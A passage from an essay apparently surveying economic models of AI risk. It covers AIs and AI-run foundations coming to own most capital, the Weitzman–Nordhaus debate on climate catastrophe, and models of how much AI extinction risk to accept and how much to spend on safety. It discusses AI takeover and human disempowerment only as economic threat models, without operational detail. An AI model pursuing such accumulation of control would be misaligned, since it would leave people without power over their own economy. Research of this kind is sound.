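Different conclusions also need different numbers of assumptions. A claim about how fast output could grow may need only three of the ten, and the probability that all three hold is 0.6 cubed, or 22%. So a single probability for a whole paper is not very informative, and it is better to ask which assumptions each claim needs.

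### Which conclusions fail?

One commenter on Kulveit's essay agreed that economists can easily write down rigorous but misguided models, but asked for examples of conclusions that fail once AIs buy things or influence what people want. To the commenter, forecasts of very fast growth, or of a shrinking share of income for human labour, still seemed sound. After reading a detailed critique of Trammell's essay, the commenter thought most of it came down to two worries, that AI might be misaligned and that law, democracy and markets might break down. The commenter thought a short disclaimer about both would be enough.

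Kulveit answered that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. A rich philanthropist might set up a foundation to advance science, put AIs in charge because people would be less reliable, and let the foundation keep and reinvest everything it earns. The AIs would do what the founder asked and the courts would protect the foundation's property, but no person would receive or control the income. This would satisfy the disclaimer, and people's share of wealth could still fall towards zero.

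This is a good reply, though Trammell and Patel come close to the same idea. They predict that foundations that commit to spending slowly will own a growing share of everything. They don't consider that there might be nobody left in charge of those foundations.

Kulveit's essay also gives one clear example of the kind the commenter wanted. Some economists argue that people will always find well-paid work because of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any typist should still hire one, because typing takes time away from surgery. But if the surgeon could make a copy of herself for $1 an hour, she would never pay a slower typist more than that. Comparative advantage would still hold, but the typist couldn't live on the wage. An economist who uses it to predict good wages has assumed, probably without noticing, that AIs are scarce.

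Another commenter, an economist, said such assumptions survive because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so a small change to an accepted one is much easier to publish.

Brian Albrecht's defence of starting from the basics works better for some questions than for others. He responded to only a small part of Trammell and Patel's essay, on how much a tax on capital reduces its supply. Economists can answer that question with ordinary supply and demand for any world in which people still save and governments still tax. Mowshowitz replies that he doesn't expect the basics to hold, and isn't sure that "wealth" and "consumption" will mean anything similar to what they mean now. Still, anyone who wants to know which of the basics will fail must first work out what they imply.

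Imas defends such models without claiming that they predict anything. In the interview with Patel, he said economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting", and gave the example of David Ricardo, who came to fear in the early nineteenth century that machines would put everyone out of work. The machines did take the jobs Ricardo had in mind, but people spent their savings on services, and employment stayed high.

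Imas prefers to start from an outcome and ask what could have caused it. Earlier in 2026, for example, a widely read essay predicted that AI would shrink the economy by taking away workers' spending money. Imas worked backwards and found that such a contraction would require the rich to stop wanting anything more and to stop investing, which is very unlikely during an AI boom. Economists can also use this method to decide which data to collect, such as how much extra people will pay for a human doctor.

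An economist could apply the same method to a worse outcome by supposing that it is 2060 and people own nothing, then asking which laws, technologies and decisions led there. Imas admitted that he and Trammell "don't have any political economy in any of our models", so their current models couldn't answer that question.

### If AIs own the capital or institutions fail

The middle column of the table covers the case where AIs, or organisations they run, own most of the capital while markets and courts keep working. The last column covers the case where people survive but nobody reliably enforces property rights or collects taxes.

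| Claim | AIs own most capital | Property law and taxation fail |
|---|---|---|
| Output can grow much faster once machines do all the work | Holds | Holds only if production can continue without secure property |
| Human labour earns a vanishing share of income | Holds | Probably holds |
| Workers earn what the computing power that could replace them would earn | Holds if firms still want to hire people | Fails |
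| Poor countries stop catching up | Holds | Probably holds |
| Nearly everything goes to the people who start richest and save most | Fails | Fails |
| A small tax can keep everyone out of poverty | Holds only if people still control the government | Fails |
| Owners of capital receive nearly all the gains from AI by 2030, in the extreme scenario | Holds, but the owners may not be people | Fails |

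Most of the claims about what machines can produce survive, unlike most of the claims about which people benefit. This is a problem for Trammell and Patel, because inequality between people is their main subject and their advice to investors depends entirely on human ownership. The surviving claims also count against calling the models worthless, since several describe changes that would make a loss of human control more likely. For example, people who earn almost nothing from work have less bargaining power.

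The arithmetic of compound growth also still holds. Whoever saves the most and invests the best ends up with nearly everything, but that could be an AI. In the interview, Patel himself argued that firms and AIs that reinvest all they earn will come to dominate the economy, even if no AI ever tries to kill anyone.

Treating AIs as owners also makes the statistics harder to interpret. Patel asked about self-copying space probes, and Trammell replied that if we treat such a probe as a person that owns itself, GDP might not count its copies, just as it doesn't count children as investment. Labour's share might then look high "the way we usually count it", even as machines spread through the galaxy.

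The claim about labour's vanishing share could still be wrong, because people might quickly get all the machine-made goods they want and spend the rest of their money on human performers, carers and teachers. Trammell doubts this. He says a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yoghurt and yurts and would spend the rest on singers. But people found other things to buy, and singers still earn a tiny share of income.

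Imas is less sure, because some people value human work for its own sake. In one of his experiments, buyers offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human print, but their offers for the AI print didn't change. Nobody has collected enough data of this kind to tell how much of the economy such preferences could support.

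## How climate economics treated catastrophe

Economists were arguing about whether models of climate change leave out disaster well before anyone made a similar complaint about AI models and extinction. They had been publishing recommended carbon prices since the early 1990s, so critics could check how much those prices depended on assumptions about the worst outcomes.

### What the models calculate

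An integrated assessment model is a set of equations that links the economy to the climate. The best known is DICE, built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In DICE, production emits carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere and raises the temperature, and the higher temperature reduces production. Cutting emissions also costs money. Nordhaus searched for the path of cuts that gives the highest discounted utility over the coming centuries. On that path, the carbon price equals the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. If an extra tonne does $30 of damage, any cut that costs less than $30 a tonne is worth making.

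The harm comes from a damage function, which gives the share of output lost at each level of warming *T*. In the 2008 version of DICE it was

aT² / (1 + aT²), with a = 0.002388

so 3°C of warming costs about 2% of output and 10°C costs 19%. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how little that is. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, output ends up 55 times as large as today without warming and 44 times as large with 10°C of it. That is like growing by 1.9% a year rather than 2%. Even at 20°C, the formula leaves output 28 times as large as today.

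Weitzman contrasted this with a study of how much heat the human body can survive. After 11–12°C of warming, the places where more than half of today's population lives would get hot enough, at least once a year, to kill a person within about six hours.

Nordhaus's damage function never reaches 100%, so no amount of warming kills everyone in his model. In *Warming the World* (2000), he and Joseph Boyer included the chance of losing about 30% of world income in a catastrophe, but they averaged it into the same smooth curve. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant the function to be used for very high temperatures.

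The formula also assumes that extra wealth can easily make up for extra heat. That is reasonable if the main effect of warming is to make people buy more air conditioning, but less so if warming destroys things that money can't replace, such as health or species. When Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson included such losses in DICE, they found that much steeper emission cuts were optimal, even with no uncertainty about the temperature.

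### Extinction in the discount rate

The *Stern Review* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, included extinction only in the discount rate. Stern thought the only reason to count future people's welfare less was that those people might never exist. He therefore discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that an event such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war would wipe out humanity. At that rate, humanity has a 9.5% chance of going extinct within a century.

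Stern's discount rate of 0.1% a year is low. It gives welfare a century from now about 90% of the weight of welfare today, compared with 23% at the 1.5% rate that Nordhaus used in 2008. This difference is a large part of why Stern recommended much faster emission cuts.

Stern's hazard rate of 0.1% a year is the same whatever we do about the climate. If each year of human life has the same value, a constant rate of 0.1% makes the expected future worth 1,000 years. A policy that halved the rate would make it worth 2,000. But an economist who uses 0.1% for every policy can't count that gain, which could easily be larger than all the others.

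Using a higher discount rate for a more dangerous future makes preventing climate damage look less worthwhile. At 1% a year, welfare a century from now gets only 37% of the weight of welfare today. This approach makes sense only if the policy under study can't reduce the danger.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the chance of disaster could matter more than the discount rate. His "dismal theorem" combines uncertainty about extreme outcomes with the curvature of utility.

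The uncertainty begins with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2–4.5°C, but couldn't exclude much higher values. Their probability depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. At higher temperatures, probabilities shrink extremely fast in a thin tail, such as the bell curve's, and much more slowly in a fat tail. Weitzman fitted one distribution of each kind to the same two probabilities, a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

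| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| At least 10°C | 0.00007% | 1.4% |
| At least 12°C | 0.00000003% | 0.8% |

The two curves are almost impossible to tell apart using ordinary data, but the fat tail makes 10°C about 20,000 times as likely. (Climate scientists have since learned more. In 2021, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C.)

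Weitzman then argued that limited evidence produces fat tails by itself. Suppose we know that outcomes follow a bell curve but have to estimate its width from ten observations. If we knew the width exactly, an outcome six standard deviations below average would have a one in a billion chance. Because the curve might be wider than those ten observations suggest, the chance is about one in 10,000. More observations lower that chance, but the tail stays fat with any finite number of them.

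The more a disaster reduces people's consumption, the more they would value an extra dollar of it. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its earlier level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit.

Worse disasters are less likely, but an extra dollar is more valuable in them. Suppose the probability that consumption falls by *x* factors of ten is proportional to 1/x^10, and each factor of ten makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. A fall of two factors of ten is about 1,000 times less likely than a fall of one, so it adds less to the expected value of an extra dollar. But a fall of eleven factors is only 2.6 times less likely than a fall of ten, so it adds more. Each worse disaster after that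 adds more than the last, and the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything to guarantee a little consumption in the future. If the probability distribution has a thin tail, the probabilities eventually fall faster than the value of a dollar rises, and the expected value is finite.

Weitzman didn't believe that we should give up everything. Consumption can't fall forever, because at some point everyone is dead, so he put a limit on the loss by adapting the value of a statistical life. Let λ (lambda) be the value of avoiding the end of civilisation, in multiples of a person's consumption, and *p* the probability that it happens. With γ at 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is

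pλ / (1 + pλ)

For one person's life, λ is around 100. If civilisation were worth only that much per person, removing a 0.5% risk of losing it would be worth a third of all consumption. The share rises to 83% with a λ of 1,000, which Weitzman uses in his own example, and to 98% with a λ of 10,000. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends almost entirely on λ and the probability of catastrophe, and nobody knows either number.

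### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions that often aren't met. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) sets out the reasoning in detail. It is a draft of the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011).

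One condition is that losing all consumption must be infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagined a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, we would have to pay even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000, which is an extreme case of fanaticism. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would cost too much.

The theorem also requires the tail to be fat enough relative to γ, the curvature of utility. To test this, Nordhaus looked at how far output per person had fallen over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe collapses were surprisingly common, and falls of more than half made up about 1% of the sample. But he estimated that larger collapses became rarer so quickly that the theorem would hold only if γ were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually assume. This is useful evidence about wars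 and revolutions, but a ruined country can get help from abroad, and human extinction could not appear in any historical record.

Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is unlikely to exceed about 12°C. A firm ceiling on warming would rule out the theorem's infinite result if damage at that ceiling is also limited.

His most important objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. If an asteroid could destroy everything and no policy could stop the worst impacts, the expected loss might be infinite without changing what we should do.

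Climate policy can greatly reduce the chance of extreme warming if Weitzman's fat-tailed estimates are roughly right. He calculated that the chance of eventually warming by at least 10°C is 3.2% if greenhouse gases stabilise at 700 parts per million, but only 0.8% at 500. So the objection undermines the theorem as a general guide to policy, but there is still a case for insuring against extreme warming.

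In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted that Nordhaus had a point about how to combine estimates from different climate studies, but thought that correcting for it would still leave a disturbing risk. He also noted that Nordhaus objected to the utility function behind the infinite result but used the same kind in his own models.

Weitzman called infinity "a side show". He worried that the recommended policy could change greatly with arbitrary choices about where to cut off the tail of the probability distribution or how to describe damage at high temperatures. He still wanted economists to do cost-benefit analysis, as long as they tried many assumptions about extremes and told policymakers how much the results varied.

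Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether we can wait and see. Nordhaus thought people could learn as the climate warms and change course if things look bad. Weitzman replied that the gases stay in the air too long for that to work. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be around 650 a century later, compared with 280 before industrialisation.

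### "Very little"

In 2013, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck published *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, and its summary began "Very little". He called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for policy analysis. He argued that economists could get almost any carbon price by choosing a different discount rate, that the models' damage functions had no basis in theory or data, and that the models provided no information about a climate catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to act. Worse, he said, their precise-looking results made people think economists knew more than they did.

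Pindyck wanted economists to start by listing plausible catastrophes, giving each a rough probability, and asking how much it is worth paying to make them less likely. He tried a version of this in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), asking experts how likely climate change was to cause losses such as a fifth or more of world output, and how large an emission cut would prevent them. The answers implied a carbon price of $200 a tonne or more, or $80–100 when he removed outliers and kept only the most confident experts. Both were well above the American government's figure at the time. His method is easier to follow than a large model, but it relies just as heavily on guesses.

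Other economists defended the models. In a 2017 review of how the American government used them, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock thought it better to improve the models than to abandon them. Regulators have to compare the costs and benefits of rules on cars and power stations, and without an estimate of the harm from carbon, they may in effect count that harm as zero. John Weyant of Stanford argued the same year that the models had taught people a lot about the choices they face.

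Pindyck's criticism applies best to models that weigh climate damage against the cost of preventing it. Many integrated assessment models instead find the cheapest way to meet a target that governments have chosen, such as limiting warming to 2°C. These models don't need a damage function, so omitting catastrophe is not a flaw in them. But the choice of target depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

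### Adding tipping points

Some economists responded by adding abrupt, irreversible changes to the models. These changes occur when part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, crosses a threshold called a tipping point. In these models, warming makes crossing a tipping point more likely, so cutting emissions reduces the risk of disaster as well as ordinary damage.

Thomas Lontzek and colleagues (2015) added one uncertain tipping event to a version of DICE. Adding it raised the optimal carbon price by about 50% even on cautious assumptions, and by more than 200% when the event was fast and severe. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger (2016) allowed three tipping points to affect one another and found that the optimal price nearly doubled. Yongyang Cai and colleagues (2016) modelled five interacting tipping points and found that the optimal price rose from $15 to $116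 a tonne.

A later estimate was much lower. Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021) combined existing studies of eight climate tipping points and found that the tipping points together raised the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide by about 25%, with a one-in-ten chance that they more than doubled it.

Economists can include catastrophe in these models, and doing so raised the recommended carbon price in all four studies. The increase ranged from a quarter to nearly eightfold, depending on what the researchers assumed about the size of the damage, how fast it would arrive and how much people dislike risk. These results answer Pindyck's complaint that the models leave out catastrophes, but they equally support Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary choices. All four studies modelled lasting economic damage, and none included human extinction.

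### Several catastrophes at once

Climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, and Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that evaluating each one separately can lead to bad decisions. Even if averting each catastrophe is worth the cost on its own, averting all of them may not be.

Suppose there are five equally bad threats to people's consumption. We would give up 20% of consumption forever to remove any one of them, and removing one costs only 15%. With γ at 2, removing *n* of them is as good as multiplying consumption by

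(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85^n

The benefits add up (the 0.25 comes from 1/0.8 = 1.25), while each cost takes another 15% of what is left.

| Threats removed | Gain, as a permanent change in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3% |
| 2 | +8.4% |
| 3 | +7.5% |
| 4 | +4.4% |
| 5 | −0.2% |

The best choice is to remove two. Removing all five is slightly worse than removing none, although each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The amounts we would pay to remove each one separately add up to 100% of consumption.

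The problem comes from the size of the costs. If removing each threat cost 1% of consumption instead of 15%, we should remove all five. So someone who proposes a precaution against one catastrophe can mostly ignore the others, unless the precaution would take a large part of the world's income.

How much it is worth paying to remove one catastrophic threat depends on what the others would do. If the others would make people poorer, removing the first is worth more, because poorer people suffer more from a further loss. If the others would kill everyone, removing the first is worth less, because there may be nobody left to benefit.

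### Runaway computers

Weitzman and Nordhaus both briefly mentioned AI in this debate. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" with pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and a few other threats that might be as bad as extreme climate change. He suspected that climate change was the worst of them but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He gave reasons to worry less about asteroids and genetically modified crops, but none to worry less about computers. We know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, he argued, and nature has already tested countless genetic mutations.

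Two years later, Weitzman wrote that each threat on his list, which now included "runaway rogue computers", might deserve its own rough estimate of extreme outcomes and what to do about them. Nordhaus ended his draft by listing "robotic enslavement" among the events that give economists reason to pay attention to tails. Neither went on to estimate how likely the threat from machines was or how much it would be worth paying to prevent it.

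## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept and how much to pay to reduce it

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed the danger from AI against its benefits, which neither Weitzman nor Nordhaus had done. He asked how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone.

### How long to use a dangerous AI

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it. To simplify the algebra, he assumes that all the growth and danger come at the start, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. He calls his risk figures "completely made up".

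Another year of use gives people 10% more consumption in every later year, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life. A typical value of a statistical life in the United States is $10 million for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times average yearly consumption, which he puts at $40,000. The expected loss is therefore 0.01 × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so people should keep using the AI. In general, they should continue as long as

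δ × v ≤ g

where δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. With Jones's numbers, they should stop when *v* reaches 10.

Population size and the discount rate multiply both sides, so they cancel. Even 10^16 future lives would not change the answer, because in this model every later generation also enjoys the extra wealth.

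As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, then

v = 6 + ln c for γ = 1 (logarithmic utility)

v = 7c − 1 for γ = 2

With logarithmic utility, *v* reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, which means people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, *v* reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

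The table gives the best choice for other levels of danger. The rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the other two follow from his formulas.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Years of use, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Years of use, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

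With logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% a year but never start if it is 2%, because the expected loss is then 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is still 10%. A safer AI can lead people to accept more risk in total, because they use it for much longer.

Curvature matters so much because it determines whether there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. With γ at 2, the benefit of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility the benefit has no limit, so enough wealth can make up for almost any risk.

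### Longer lives

An AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones adds this possibility in a second model, where society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited, and the death rate may halve, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

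| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives justify accepting far more extinction risk than unlimited wealth does. An extra luxury adds less to people's well-being the richer they are, but an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in this way. Jones discounts future benefits by 1% a year and adds the 1% annual chance of dying, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of benefits a third more valuable. That justifies a risk of up to 25%, even if nobody gets any richer.

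Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off anyway. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

This last result depends on counting extra people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a growing population. He also gives an example with a fixed number of births a year, in which doubling life expectancy doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. If the population had a fixed limit, longer lives would mean fewer births, and someone who values every year of life equally would see no gain. The result also assumes that people can't get the same cures, perhaps a little later, from a safer AI.

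### A much lower tolerance

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask a similar question and mostly get far smaller numbers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable.) In their model, an AI that can do all human work takes over the important decisions. If it shares human goals and can correct its mistakes about them, the economy grows by as much as 30% a year and people live in abundance. Everyone dies at once if its goals are wrong from the start, or later if it starts with good goals but can't correct them when circumstances change.

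With their preferred curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28%. Certain extinction is acceptable only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. These results are nearly the same because, at that discount rate, everything after year 196 gets only 0.28% of the total weight. If the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should never build the AI.

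Much of the gap between these figures and Jones's comes from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner set the benefit of being alive to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the benefit would fall to zero only at about 85 cents a year. This makes a year of ordinary life extremely valuable, especially when the utility function is strongly curved.

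The table shows how many years of consumption a year of life is worth under their assumptions, and how much risk would be acceptable if a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model. Growth is 30% with AI and 1.75% without it.

| Curvature | Implied value of a year of life | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
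| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, 430 years of consumption is about $17 million, and 47,000 years is $1.9 billion. No government values a year of life anywhere near that highly. With the more ordinary value for a year of life, the acceptable risk still depends on curvature, but at a curvature of 1.5 it is nearly sixty times as high as the risk Growiec and Prettner report.

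They prefer a curvature (γ) above 1 because most of the studies they cite find this in people's behaviour. Danial Lashkari questions this in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, using studies of how the value of a statistical life varies with income. These studies find that it rises by 0.5–1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's model it would rise by 1.2% with γ at 1 and by 2.2% with γ at 2. To match the studies, γ would have to be between 0.3 and 0.8.

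With γ at 0.5, people would tolerate more danger than in the logarithmic case. Their *v* would fall as they got richer, and they should use Jones's AI, with its 1% yearly risk, forever, even though it would certainly kill everyone eventually. The expected value would keep growing while the chance of survival shrank towards zero, as it does for the dying person who keeps accepting the devil's offers. Jones finds it unappealing that people with γ at 1 or less should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. But rejecting a value of γ because of what it implies is a moral judgement, and we can't learn from measurements at ordinary incomes how people would feel about becoming 55 times richer.

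### How much to spend on safety

If people are going to build advanced AI anyway, it may be more useful to ask how much they should spend to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts by comparing the risk from AI with that from Covid-19. The disease posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

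The value of a statistical life gives a more direct estimate. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year. But this is the value of removing the risk completely, and safety spending may remove only a little of it.

In Jones's full model, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. If people spend a share *s* of GDP on safety in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is

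0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Jones ignores future generations and sets γ at 2. He finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, which lowers it to 0.67%. When he varies one assumption at a time, the best share ranges from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if people also count one future generation. He then draws the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best share averages 8.1%, but in a third of the draws it is zero, typically because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

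These shares are too high given Jones's own inputs. In the March 2025 version of the paper, he counts ten years of spending when he calculates how much it reduces risk, but only one year when he calculates its cost. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

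The table shows what happens if we count the cost of all ten years and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

| Assumptions | Jones's share of GDP | Share with all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| People also count one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With a 5% risk, the lower of two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the corrected share would be about 8%. Large spending can therefore still be justified, but that requires a higher risk, more concern for future generations or more effective spending than Jones assumed.

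Effectiveness is the hardest of these to estimate. Jones describes it in terms of what spending a year's GDP, about $29 trillion in the United States, would achieve, and we can learn very little from that about the next $10 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers Americans' risk of death by three in a million. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 1.2 in a million. The early money would therefore be worth spending if it were two and a half times as effective as he assumes. This is quite plausible, since researchers would presumably do the most promising work first, but nobody has measured it.

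Spending on safety may also be hard to separate from slowing AI down. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans thinks a dramatic slowdown is the only known way to reduce the risk, and that people won't accept one because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main cost of safety would be lost growth, which Jones's spending model leaves out.

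### What asteroid defence implies

Gans also reported an objection from the Yale economist Judith Chevalier that societies don't behave as if preventing extinction were worth $10 million a life. Chevalier (2025) tests this in *Existential AI risk* using the example of asteroids, which could also kill everyone and which NASA has learned to deflect.

Chevalier puts the risk that an asteroid wipes out the American population at 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that NASA's programme has halved it, a reduction of 12 in a million over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, so the government paid at most about $750,000 per life saved. Jones's model would imply spending ten times as much, $7.5 million per life, over the same period.

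Her calculation treats any asteroid that could destroy a city as killing all Americans if it hits the United States. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still low. The figure is also an average, so if further spending would achieve less per dollar, the government could value lives more highly and still be right to stop at $3 billion.

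Low spending on preventing extinction doesn't show that people care little about it. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge tiny probabilities, and that countries may leave the work to others because everyone benefits from it. Both problems are probably worse for AI, because people disagree about the probability and a country that limits AI may lose business to its rivals.

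Even if a life is valued at $750,000, removing a 1% risk would be worth $7,500 per American, or about $2.5 trillion in total. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about one in 25,000. Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI. Her objection is mainly a reason to doubt that governments will make that investment.

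### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they give no weight to future generations. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution.

Their proposal covers nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and estimate the chance of one from these three sources at about 1.85% in the next decade. They think their proposal would lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five out of every nine people, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

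They then choose assumptions that make prevention look less attractive. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. They also assume the government pays all the costs immediately, the benefits arrive only after ten years, and the discount rate is 7%. The benefits still come to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if only they are counted.

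The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of versions of our world that fit the evidence and saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. They consider 0.5 points a better estimate, which would make the benefits several times the costs.

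AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the spending, and most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. The proposal would still be justified if the AI spending achieved nothing, so the overall result doesn't show that spending on AI safety is worthwhile. But the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 65,000.

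Shulman and Thornley think voters would throw out a government that followed the usual longtermist argument. If failing to bring future generations into existence would be an overwhelming moral loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or pay scientists high salaries not to work on dangerous technologies. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much as those policies. Voters who care about the distant future could still choose to fund extras, such as refuges that would help survivors rebuild.

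Growiec and Prettner give much larger sums. With γ at 1, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because their economy would grow by 30% a year, and consuming an eighth as much would set them back only about seven years. It is also the most they should pay to remove the whole risk for certain, which is not an available option. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but a high willingness to pay supports this only if more spending would reduce the risk.

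### The paradox of doom

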